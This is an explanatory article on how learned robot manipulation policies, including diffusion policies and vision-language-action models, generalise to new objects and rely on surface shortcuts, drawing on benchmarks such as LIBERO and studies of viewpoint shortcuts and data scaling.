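# How learned robot manipulation generalises to new objects, and when it pursues the wrong goal

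## How robots learn to handle objects, and what a new object demands

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with moving objects on purpose, such as grasping a cup, opening a drawer or folding a shirt. For a long time, engineers programmed these movements by hand, for known parts in known places. Much current work instead uses a *policy*, a learned function that takes the robot's observations, usually camera images and its joint angles, and returns actions for the arm and gripper. A policy learns from a limited set of objects and must then handle others. Any difference between the situations a policy is trained in and those it is used in is called a *distribution shift*. Under such a shift, some policies fumble, while others move as smoothly as before but towards the wrong object.

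### Demonstrations and rewards

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines a manipulation task by a distribution over starting states and a test $g$ that returns 1 when the world is in a goal state and 0 otherwise. The ideal policy maximises the expected sum of $g$ over an episode. For the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the test would include a condition of the form In(bowl, drawer). Because the test depends only on the outcome, it cannot distinguish between two policies that reach the same outcome for different reasons.

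In *imitation learning*, the policy learns from demonstrations. A person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records each observation and the matching action, and the network then learns to reproduce the action from the observation. This simplest form of imitation is called behavioural cloning. Its training objective compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones and does not include the goal test $g$, so the method relies on a good enough copy also reaching the goal. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target. From some positions, the tool can go round the block on either the left or the right. A policy that averaged the two paths would steer between them and hit the block, so a good imitator has to represent both options and then commit to one.

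In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns from a score instead of a recorded answer. It acts, receives a reward, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes a recent manipulation example called RECAP. RECAP trains one network to estimate how well an attempt is going, and a policy that takes as an extra input how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. RECAP still combines the robot's own attempts with demonstrations and human corrections. An untrained arm will almost never put a bowl in a drawer by chance, so a reward that arrives only at the goal gives it very little to learn from. Liu and colleagues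 turned to demonstrations for this reason, and training on demonstrations from the target robot remains the default way to adapt a large policy.

### From noise to a movement

Recent policies usually output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), outputs chunks of 50 actions, which is one second of movement at the system's top rate of 50 actions a second.

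A diffusion policy makes such a chunk from random numbers. The network of Chi and colleagues estimates the noise in a random sequence, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats until the sequence is a usable movement. The robot carries out the first part of the movement, then the policy uses new images to produce another sequence. Across 15 tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones by an average of 46.9 per cent.

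Flow matching is a close relative, and Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in frontier systems. *Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation Models* (2026) gives the recipe in compact form. Take a demonstrated chunk $a$ and a chunk of random noise $a_0$ of the same size, and draw a straight line between them:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement) and is unrelated to time on the robot's clock. Along the line, $a_t$ changes at the constant rate $a - a_0$. The network receives the blended chunk $a_t$, $t$ and the robot's observations, and it learns to predict that rate, called the velocity. Its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and $a - a_0$. For example, if the whole chunk were a single number, with noise −0.4 and demonstrated value 0.6, the network would receive 0.1 at $t = 0.5$ and should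 predict 1.0.

To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions. With step size $\delta$ the update is

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, t, \text{observation})$$

where $v$ is the network's output. Black and colleagues take ten steps of 0.1. During training the network cannot know which noise sample went with which demonstration, so the best it can learn is the average of $a - a_0$ over all pairs that fit what it sees. Near $t=0$ that average still blends the leftward and the rightward push. As the chunk leans towards one of them the other drops out of the average, and the policy commits.

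This procedure uses the observation only to condition an average. If the colour of a mug and the shape of its handle predict the demonstrated action chunk equally well, a network can reach the same loss with either. Which one it uses depends on its architecture, what it learned earlier and the course of training.

### Adding an instruction

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that also takes a written instruction and that starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *RT-2*. They divided each dimension of the arm's motion into 256 steps and wrote every action as a short string of whole numbers, so that a model built to answer questions about pictures could also output robot actions. They trained it on both web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months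 in an office kitchen. π0 also starts from a vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, but adds an "action expert" of 300 million, which uses flow matching to produce action chunks from two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles.

The instruction is one more condition on the average in the flow-matching formula. To follow it, the policy has to link the words to the right object in the current image, which researchers call *grounding*. Web pretraining should help, since it includes pictures of many more mugs than any robot has handled. It does not supply new movements. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2's physical skills stayed within those in the robot data, while web knowledge let the model use them in more situations.

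### Four kinds of novelty

"New object" can mean several things, and a policy may manage one and fail another.

A *new instance of a known category* is the least demanding kind of new object. *Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase for objects of the same category that differ mainly in colour, size and geometry. The system it describes trains on a single mug and then picks up others. The policy must recognise the object despite its different appearance and adjust the grip.

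Handling an object from a *new category with the same function* requires more. When Brohan and colleagues prompted RT-2 to reason in words before acting, it picked out a rock as an improvised hammer. A rock looks little like a hammer, but a person can strike with either. The demonstration covered only the choice of the rock, and striking a nail with it would be a further skill.

With *familiar objects in exchanged places*, the soup, for example, stands where the sauce used to stand. The policy has to take the location from the current image, though it has no new objects to recognise. *A new request in a familiar scene* changes only the words. In *LIBERO-Plus*, for example, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept a simulated scene and replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce".

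### A mug and a hook

Success in training doesn't show which rule a robot has learned. In a hypothetical example, a robot learns to hang a mug on a hook. Every demonstration has a red mug on the left of the table, a red bowl on the right, and the hook on a stand behind them. One policy learns to go to the red object on the left and carry whatever is there to the hook, while another learns to bring the handle over the hook. Both policies behave the same way every time in the training setup.

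The rule about the red thing uses *surface features*. These are properties such as colour, texture, background, viewpoint or usual position, which can predict the right action in training without being the reason it is right. A surface feature is a *shortcut* when a policy relies on it instead of that reason. The rule about the handle uses *relational structure*, because the relation between handle and hook makes the action right whatever the mug looks like.

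| Change to the training scene | "Go to the red thing on the left" | "Bring the handle over the hook" |
|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth | Hangs the mug | Hangs the mug |
| Blue mug in place of the red one | No object fits the rule, so the result is open | Hangs the blue mug |
| Red colander with a loop in place of the mug, request "hang up the colander" | Grips the colander like a mug and may drop it | Brings the loop over the hook, if it treats the loop as a handle |
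| Mug and bowl exchange places | Carries the bowl to the hook | Hangs the mug |
| Request becomes "put the mug in the bowl" | Carries the mug to the hook | Carries the mug to the hook |

When the colander and the bowl swap places, the arm reaches, grips and lifts as well as before, but it takes the bowl instead of the colander. This may be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Dropping the colander, by contrast, is a *capability failure*, in which the policy acts incompetently.

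Both policies go wrong under the new request. Learning the right relation for one task does not help when the instruction calls for another, so a policy must represent relations and use the instruction to select among them. Real networks do not contain rules in English, and they can mix the two kinds of cue. For example, a policy might choose an object by its position and then shape its grip based on the handle's appearance.

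The changes in the table also differ in whether they alter the required action. A *nuisance change*, such as the tablecloth, alters the scene or the wording but leaves the required action the same. A *counterfactual change*, such as the swapped positions or the new request, makes a different action the right one. Both terms come from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The distinction depends somewhat on how finely one describes an action. A blue mug with a wider handle needs a slightly different grip, but the target and the goal are unchanged, so most people would count it as a nuisance change.

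If a policy fails when the tablecloth is changed, it was relying on the tablecloth or on something that changed with it. If it still succeeds, we learn little about how it chooses objects, because the old movement still works. Testing how it chooses requires a counterfactual change, after which the old movement is no longer the right one.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Many of the experiments on this question use LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm. Liu and colleagues built it to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge between them. They drew instruction templates from a large collection of videos of human activity, generated 130 tasks, and recorded 50 human demonstrations for each. Researchers now mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

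- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and only their positions tell them apart.
- **Object.** Every task is to pick up one particular item and place it in a basket. *TGRPO* (2025) lists alphabet soup, cream cheese, ketchup and milk among the items.
- **Goal.** The objects and their places stay fixed, and the request changes.
- **Long.** These are longer tasks with varied objects, layouts and goals, taken from a larger suite of 100.

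The suite names can mislead. *Chain of World* (2026) fairly describes the Object suite as a test of object recognition, but the policy has usually already trained on those objects. The starting positions also hardly vary, so a policy that had memorised roughly where to reach would do nearly as well. In the scene file that Liu and colleagues print for the drawer task, the bowl starts within a square five centimetres across, and the cabinet within a square two centimetres across.

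Scores on the standard LIBERO suites are now close to the ceiling. Kadam and Parsa list averages between 97 and 99 per cent, some of them from models that had no robot training before the LIBERO demonstrations. But when Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, one of the high scorers, a blank instruction, its success on the Object suite stayed largely the same, so it could evidently infer the task from the scene alone. A policy can't do this in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, but it could still treat each instruction as the label of a memorised movement. High success on LIBERO is therefore compatible with either of the rules in the mug example.

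### Where the views part

Fei and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that current VLAs rely more on remembered positions than on what objects are. On this view, imitation tends to produce shortcuts, and a high score often means that the test allowed the same shortcuts as the training. Others blame narrow data. Black and colleagues, who trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, expect diverse experience to bring robustness and generalisation, much as it did for language models. The two views imply different outcomes as the data grow. If narrow demonstrations cause the reliance on surface features, enough variety should remove it, including under counterfactual changes, but if the cause is the way policies learn, more variety may only move the failures to situations the data do not cover.

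Zhu and colleagues prefer to build some of the structure in. Their policy receives the three-dimensional shapes of the objects that matter to the task, but not the background. The wider proposal is an *object-relative representation*, which describes an action in relation to an object or its parts, as in "lower the handle onto the hook", rather than to the room or the image. Critics can ask who decides which objects and parts matter, and what happens when that choice is wrong. Another view treats the whole problem as *analogical transfer*, in which the robot reuses a skill by matching things in the new situation to those that played the same role in the old one, such as a colander's loop to a mug's handle. This could extend the skill to new categories of object, which a stored description of mugs doesn't cover. It also requires a way for the robot to find the right match when several are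 available. A bowl can be matched to a mug by colour, location or capacity to hold water, but none of these matches helps the robot hang the bowl on a hook.

The views also differ on why a robot reaches smoothly for the wrong object. It may have misinterpreted the image, failed to connect the instruction to the scene, or learned to pursue a goal other than the one its demonstrators intended. Training on more varied scenes might fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

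## The view that policies rely on surface cues

Behavioural cloning scores a policy on how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions, regardless of which cues it uses. Some researchers therefore expect imitation to produce policies that rely on shortcuts. They argue that ordinary tests cannot detect a shortcut, and that a shortcut can even predict the demonstrations better than the real cause does. They also argue that robot datasets contain many shortcuts because of how laboratories collect them.

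### Equal scores, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which one it returns. D'Amour and colleagues varied only such details in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting predictors did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests designed to expose the cues they used.

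In the mug example, the rule about the red thing and the rule about the handle both fit every demonstration, including any held back for testing, so the data don't favour either rule. In other datasets, using the wrong cue makes predictions more accurate. Some networks that diagnose skin lesions, for example, rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks reflect a judgement that may not be recoverable from the rest of the photograph, so the most accurate predictor for that dataset has to use them.

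Underspecification implies only that the choice is arbitrary, which is a weaker claim than that policies prefer shortcuts, and D'Amour and colleagues did not study robots. Earlier work on imitation learning gives a reason to expect policies to favour shortcuts.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and a network can predict the braking very well from that light. Once the network is driving, however, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so a pedestrian in the road does not set it off. If the dashboard were covered, the same network would have to learn from the road. A policy shows *causal confusion* when it treats something that accompanies the demonstrator's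 action as the cause of that action.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Successive actions in the demonstrations tend to be alike, so the previous action is a strong cue to the next one. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number on screen predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but played worse.

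A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reprint, shows the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past path had a better validation score than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it went about half as far and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, so choosing the policy with the lowest held-out error would have selected the worse driver.

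*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests were artificial, because de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cue to simplified environments by hand. However, *BPP* (2026) reports that adding a history of observations still often makes robot imitation worse, and that most high-performing policies use only the current observation. Leaving out past observations removes one source of confusion, but a single image can contain many others.

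### Two datasets with nothing in common

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace those other cues to the structure of large robot datasets, which pool collections from many laboratories. They divide whatever varies between observations into task-relevant factors $u$, such as the object's position and the instruction, which determine the right action, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera viewpoint and the background. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on $v$ as well as $u$. The irrelevant factors can help to predict the action only if $u$ and $v$ are statistically dependent in the training data.

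Their measure of this dependence is the normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a factor, in bits, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose now that the training set consists of two equally large sub-datasets with no position and no viewpoint in common, and that within each one position and viewpoint are independent. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from and nothing more. Choosing between two equal halves takes one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$. The entropy of $u$ is that one bit plus the average entropy of $u$ inside the sub-datasets, and the same goes for $v$. Putting these into the ratio gives

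$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of four entropies, those of $u$ and $v$ within each sub-dataset. With one position and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, every entropy is zero and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint gives the position away completely. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits. $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is then 8 and the ratio falls to 4/12, or one third.

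Despite the fall, the viewpoint still carries one bit about the position. There are now eight positions, which take three bits to tell apart. A policy can use the viewpoint to narrow the eight positions to four, but it has to get the other two bits from the scene or the instruction. Variety of this kind leaves the false cue in place and makes it insufficient by itself.

Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the cue itself, because a viewpoint that occurs in both no longer identifies either. For this case Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound:

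$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4-C_{\text{interleave}}}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4-C_{\text{interleave}}}$$

$C_{\text{interleave}}$ is the sum, over both factors, of the share of each sub-dataset whose values also appear in the other. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (complete overlap). Suppose each sub-dataset has two equally likely positions and two equally likely viewpoints, and the two sub-datasets have one position and one viewpoint in common. Then $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 4 and $C_{\text{interleave}}$ is 2, so the bound is one third. Without overlap, the ratio would be one half.

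The bound does not hold in general, though, because it counts which values the sub-datasets share and not how often each value occurs. Suppose the same two positions and two viewpoints appear in both sub-datasets. The first position and the first viewpoint each have a frequency of 0.9 in one sub-dataset and 0.1 in the other. Overlap is complete and the bound is 0, but the true ratio is about 0.32, because a viewpoint that is nine times as common in one sub-dataset is still a good clue to which sub-dataset a demonstration came from. The bound does hold if every shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Adding only a few demonstrations from the other camera may therefore help little.

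Xing and colleagues also suspect that the distance between sub-datasets matters. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to that factor's covariance with the action. If the viewpoints of the two sub-datasets are ten times further apart, the first change to the viewpoint weight is about ten times larger, so the model picks up viewpoint early. This may explain why policies favour images over words, since instructions differ less between robot datasets than images do. Xing and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and a result about one step of a linear model may not hold for a network with billions of parameters.

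### How fragmented the robot data are

To see whether real data look like this, Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes on which many general-purpose policies have trained. They took 27 of its sub-datasets and used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector. Their diversity score is

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\right]}$$

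where $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen episodes and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images were the same, $S$ would be 1, and it grows as they spread out. Every sub-dataset scored far below the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, a recent dataset whose makers aimed for diversity, was several orders of magnitude lower.

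The sub-datasets also have little in common. Only 165 of the 182,158 distinct tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7 per cent of pairs of sub-datasets share any task. Some sub-datasets are fragmented internally too. In one from Berkeley, people moving around happened to change the background at the same times as the task changed.

Images of a kitchen table will always look less varied than images from the web, so the gap in diversity is not alarming in itself. Low variety also does not prove that viewpoint and task are correlated. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much object positions or grasps varied, and did not identify which cues policies trained on this pool rely on.

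One example comes from SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of two of the sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. Three policies were told to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from Bridge. All three consistently went to "pick up the coke" instead, a task that only RT-1 contains. Merely failing to understand the request could have led to any behaviour, but these policies carried out a different task from their training data.

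### Swapping the viewpoints

Xing and colleagues ran a controlled test on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They removed the second bowl, so only one object could be the target and the tasks differed in where it started. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by rendering 50 recorded movements from four viewpoints each. The training data showed one set of starting positions only from one range of camera angles, and the other set only from another range. At test time they swapped the two ranges. A policy that infers the task from the camera angle will then reach for where the bowl started in training.

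Human raters watched every trial and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous or mixed attempt, and 0 for an attempt at the right task, even a failed one. The average score is the "shortcut degree". Xing and colleagues tested a diffusion policy without language, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and the pretrained π0. All three could come to rely completely on the viewpoint and never succeed at the task. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, brought success above zero in every model. Reliance on the shortcut fell before the models became competent at the task. More starting positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, perhaps because it could not interpret the added variety without an instruction.

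More variety could also do harm. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own, each viewpoint identified a single task, and MiniVLA's success under the swap dropped to zero.

The researchers chose the ranges of angles to find where each policy switches from one behaviour to the other, and the settings differ between models. The experiment therefore shows that narrow, separated data can produce the shortcut in all three models, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

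Xing and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a real robot. With a tissue bag and a snack bag both on the table, they trained π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with the snack bag, all filmed by the right. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. Next, they tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The other used an image-generation model to redraw each picture from the opposite camera's viewpoint.

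| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic views added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Synthetic views thus removed most of the shortcut, though real demonstrations did better. In another experiment, a banana always appeared with a yellow tablecloth and was filmed by one camera, while a watermelon always appeared with a bare table and was filmed by a second camera. Digitally swapping the fruit between scenes lowered the shortcut degree on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. Xing and colleagues have not tried these methods on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and the flaws in generated images would both matter more.

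Even an imperfect correlation between a surface cue and an action can cause a policy to fail. In a real-robot task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the arm has to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In the demonstrations, each movement was more common with one background colour but not exclusive to it. Rebalancing the demonstrations, using a method that finds the ones responsible for failures, brought a diffusion policy to 84 per cent success.

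### From correlation to behaviour

The theory describes the correlations available in the data. It assumes independence within each sub-dataset. The Berkeley example violates this assumption, but the violation adds correlations and so makes the problem worse. A bigger limitation is that the theory does not show whether a policy uses the correlations in its data.

The third-object experiment shows that the correlation left in a dataset is a poor predictor of the shortcut left in the policy. The new demonstrations never paired the tissue bag with the right camera or the snack bag with the left, so the camera still predicted the target perfectly for those two bags. If the third object made up half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information between target and camera would have fallen from 1 to 0.4, still well above zero. Yet the raters saw no shortcut. The policy had apparently learned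 that the instruction was the better guide and applied this to the bags as well, which is good news for anyone collecting data.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks with the same task-specific viewpoints, at three levels of separation. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. The models behaved differently, although they should have failed alike if the training data alone determined the outcome. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, took no shortcuts at any level and completed some of the swapped tasks at all three. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the one inside π0, it became highly prone to the shortcut. Using a more capable vision-language model did not reliably prevent shortcuts either. Qwen2.5-VL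 had the best average benchmark scores, but the policy built on it took many shortcuts and had few successes.

The training objective also affects how much a policy relies on shortcuts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their basic VLA never completed the requested task and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. They then trained a version to predict an internal summary of the next few moments that stays the same when the viewpoint or background changes. It reached 58 per cent success and a shortcut degree of 0.05. That version had also trained on altered copies of the data that the basic one lacked, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the objective. Their tests on LIBERO-Plus, with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, give a fairer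 comparison. A policy with the same architecture and the same altered data averaged 38 per cent without the new objective and 69 per cent with it. Those tests measure robustness to nuisance changes, not whether the policy chooses the right object. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies in Visual Imitation Learning*, found that policies cope better with new camera angles when their design keeps detailed visual information all the way to the part of the network that produces actions.

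There is good evidence that narrow data allow policies trained by imitation to rely on shortcuts, that many current policies do so, and that their scores on familiar pairings of task and viewpoint do not reveal it. SmolVLA is a counterexample to the stronger claim that imitation on narrow data must lead to shortcuts.

### Finding the relevant variables by experiment

Some researchers reply that a robot can find out which factors matter by changing them. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random subsets of its input variables hidden. They then ran it with different subsets hidden and kept the choice that earned the most reward. This identified the true causes within tens of episodes on two simple control tasks. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, later removed the need for rewards or further questions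 to the demonstrator by varying the starting state, though they too tested only simple control systems.

*Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation Policies* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example for manipulation, a method called CREST. The robot solves one arrangement of a block-stacking task in a rough simulator. CREST then changes a single variable, such as the colour of a block, and has the robot repeat the same movement. It adds the variable to the policy's inputs if the stack fails, and otherwise treats it as irrelevant. With ten blocks there were 70 variables, and CREST kept five: two position coordinates for each of the two blocks in the stack, and the height of the lower one.

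A policy that never receives the colours cannot learn to depend on them. Lee and colleagues trained policies on half the range of colours and tested them on the other half, in ten independent runs. Without further training, an ordinary network that received all the variables worked in none of the runs, and the best network with reduced inputs worked in nine. When the colours did not change, the ordinary network worked in four runs and the reduced-input network in all ten. On a real robot, the ordinary network stacked the block in one of ten attempts and the reduced-input network in six. A reference policy with the correct solution built in succeeded in all ten.

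CREST needs a simulator that contains everything likely to vary, a controller that can already make the movement, and variables that can be changed one at a time. A camera image does not provide such separate variables, since a block's colour and position affect the same pixels. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the variables in one of their tasks, their method did worse.

A further difficulty is that colour, which is normally irrelevant to stacking, matters when the instruction is "put the red block on the blue one". A policy that takes instructions therefore has to retain information about colour but use it only when an instruction requires it.

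## The view that varied experience is enough

Some researchers think varied experience is enough, without the simulator and list of variables that CREST needs. In their view, a surface feature can serve as a shortcut only while it predicts the right action. If the bottles in the demonstrations come in thirty colours and stand in thirty kitchens, neither the colour nor the kitchen predicts where the gripper should go, and a policy that relies on either will have a higher training error. The bottle's shape and position still predict the grip, so training favours them without anyone having to specify in advance that they matter. The policy can still use colour when a request depends on it.

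Supporters of this view argue that each new object or room eliminates some of the wrong rules that fitted the earlier data. A robot can still rely on a cue that never varied, so much depends on what counts as varied experience in practice. Supporters count demonstrations, pretraining on other data, and the robot's own trial and error as such experience.

### Thirty-two objects in thirty-two places

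Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how quickly elimination works for demonstrations. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which a person can carry between locations without a robot, and then ran over 15,000 trials on real robot arms. Each diffusion policy learned a single task. In one of the two main tasks, the robot picks up a drink bottle, tilts it over a mug as if to pour, and sets it down on a red coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. Testers gave each step of a task up to three points without knowing which policy they were watching. Dividing the total by the maximum gave a score between 0 and 1.

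The researchers first kept the place fixed and varied the objects. After training on 8 sets of objects, the policies scored above 0.8 on new objects of the same kind, and after 32 sets they scored above 0.9. When the researchers fixed the objects and varied the place, scores also rose, but more slowly at first. New places were evidently harder for these policies than new objects. In a third experiment, each of 32 places had its own objects, and every test used new objects in a new place.

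The improvement roughly followed a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta N^{\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $N$ is the number of training objects, places or pairs of the two, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results, with $\alpha$ negative. Lin and colleagues used this curve to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. The policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, so 37 times as many pairs would shrink the gap to a perfect score from 0.067 to 0.01. That implies an $\alpha$ of about −0.5, so halving the gap takes roughly four times as many pairs.

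Lin and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they fitted each curve to only six points. They also left out a constant term for errors that more data of this kind would never remove, because six points were too few to estimate it. The fit therefore cannot rule out a shortcut that persists in every new place, which would cause such errors.

Adding demonstrations in the same scenes helped much less than adding new scenes. With 16 places and four sets of objects in each, the scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although more than 6,400 were available. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many places as possible, with one set of objects and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this approach on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and four people gathered the data in one afternoon. In new places with new objects, success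 rates were 87.5 per cent for the towel and 90 per cent for the charger, close to the 85 per cent for pouring and 92.5 per cent for the mouse. For pouring, however, some rooms were well below the average, and the standard deviation across the eight test environments was 19 percentage points.

Pretraining was essential. The policies used DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of images, and Lin and colleagues continued to train all of it on the demonstrations. This version scored 0.90 on pouring. The same network scored 0.03 without pretraining, and 0.00 with pretraining but no further training. Larger pretrained networks also did better, with scores rising from 0.66 for the smallest to 0.90 for the largest. Training on thirty-two bottles and mugs was therefore enough to adapt a network that could already pick out objects, but not nearly enough to teach an untrained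 network to do so.

The study also adds to the doubts about using held-out demonstrations as a test. One policy, trained with only a small set of added weights in the vision network adjustable, predicted human actions in the test environments better than the fully trained policy (a mean squared error of 0.0049 against 0.006), but it scored lower on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

### What stayed the same in every place

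The bottle could start almost anywhere within the arm's reach, so these policies could not have memorised where to reach, as a policy can in the LIBERO Object suite. The results are therefore good evidence of transfer to new instances of a known category.

However, some things did not vary. In the pouring task, the same red coaster lay about ten centimetres to the right of the mug in every environment. One policy might learn to put the bottle on the red circle, and another to put it ten centimetres to the right of the mug. Both would fit all the demonstrations and get full marks in all the tests. Lin and colleagues could tell them apart by moving the coaster, but not by adding more bottles and kitchens.

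The scenes could contain any amount of clutter, but never a second object of the category the robot had to handle. Each policy also had only one task, so it received no instruction. The robot therefore never had to choose between two bottles, or between pouring from a bottle and putting it away. A success rate of about 90 per cent under these conditions shows that varied demonstrations can teach a skill that carries over to new bottles, but not that the policy can work out which object a person means.

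### Cleaning a stranger's kitchen

The most ambitious case for variety in robots that take instructions is π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the successor to π0. Its developers at Physical Intelligence wanted a mobile robot to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. They do not think collecting more robot data can achieve this by itself, because no company could record every situation that might come up in cleaning a kitchen, so they rely on many different kinds of data.

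Only about 400 hours of the training data come from mobile robots working in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples come from other sources. Some show other robots, including ones fixed to a table in a laboratory. In others, the model has to caption a web image, answer a question about it or locate an object in it. Others pair robot images with the name of the next step, such as "pick up the cutting board". In the second phase, the developers specialise the model for household work and add examples in which a person talks the robot through a task one step at a time.

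When the robot works, the model first writes the next step in words and then produces the movement for that step:

$$\pi(a, s \mid o, \ell) = \pi(s \mid o, \ell)\;\pi(a \mid o, s)$$

In this formula $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the overall instruction, $s$ the step in words and $a$ the action chunk. Given "put away the dishes", the model might write "pick up the plate". The movement then depends on the images and on "pick up the plate", but not on the original request. This lets the two halves learn from different data, with web images and spoken guidance improving the choice of step and demonstrations from other robots improving the movement. A person can also read the chosen step and notice when it names the wrong object, though this does not show whether the arm will go to the object named.

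According to Black and colleagues, the robot can work for 10 to 15 minutes in an unfamiliar home, hang up towels and make beds, and it needs the mixture of data to generalise well. They call this a proof of concept. A new home changes the cupboards, light, crockery and layout all at once, so it is a much harder test than a new tablecloth. A policy tied to one room's appearance would fail it. But many of the jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, are also what people usually do with those objects. A robot that had learned household habits would do well at them without following the request closely. Finding out whether the robot follows requests or habits would take an unusual request, such as leaving the plates and putting the sponge in the drawer.

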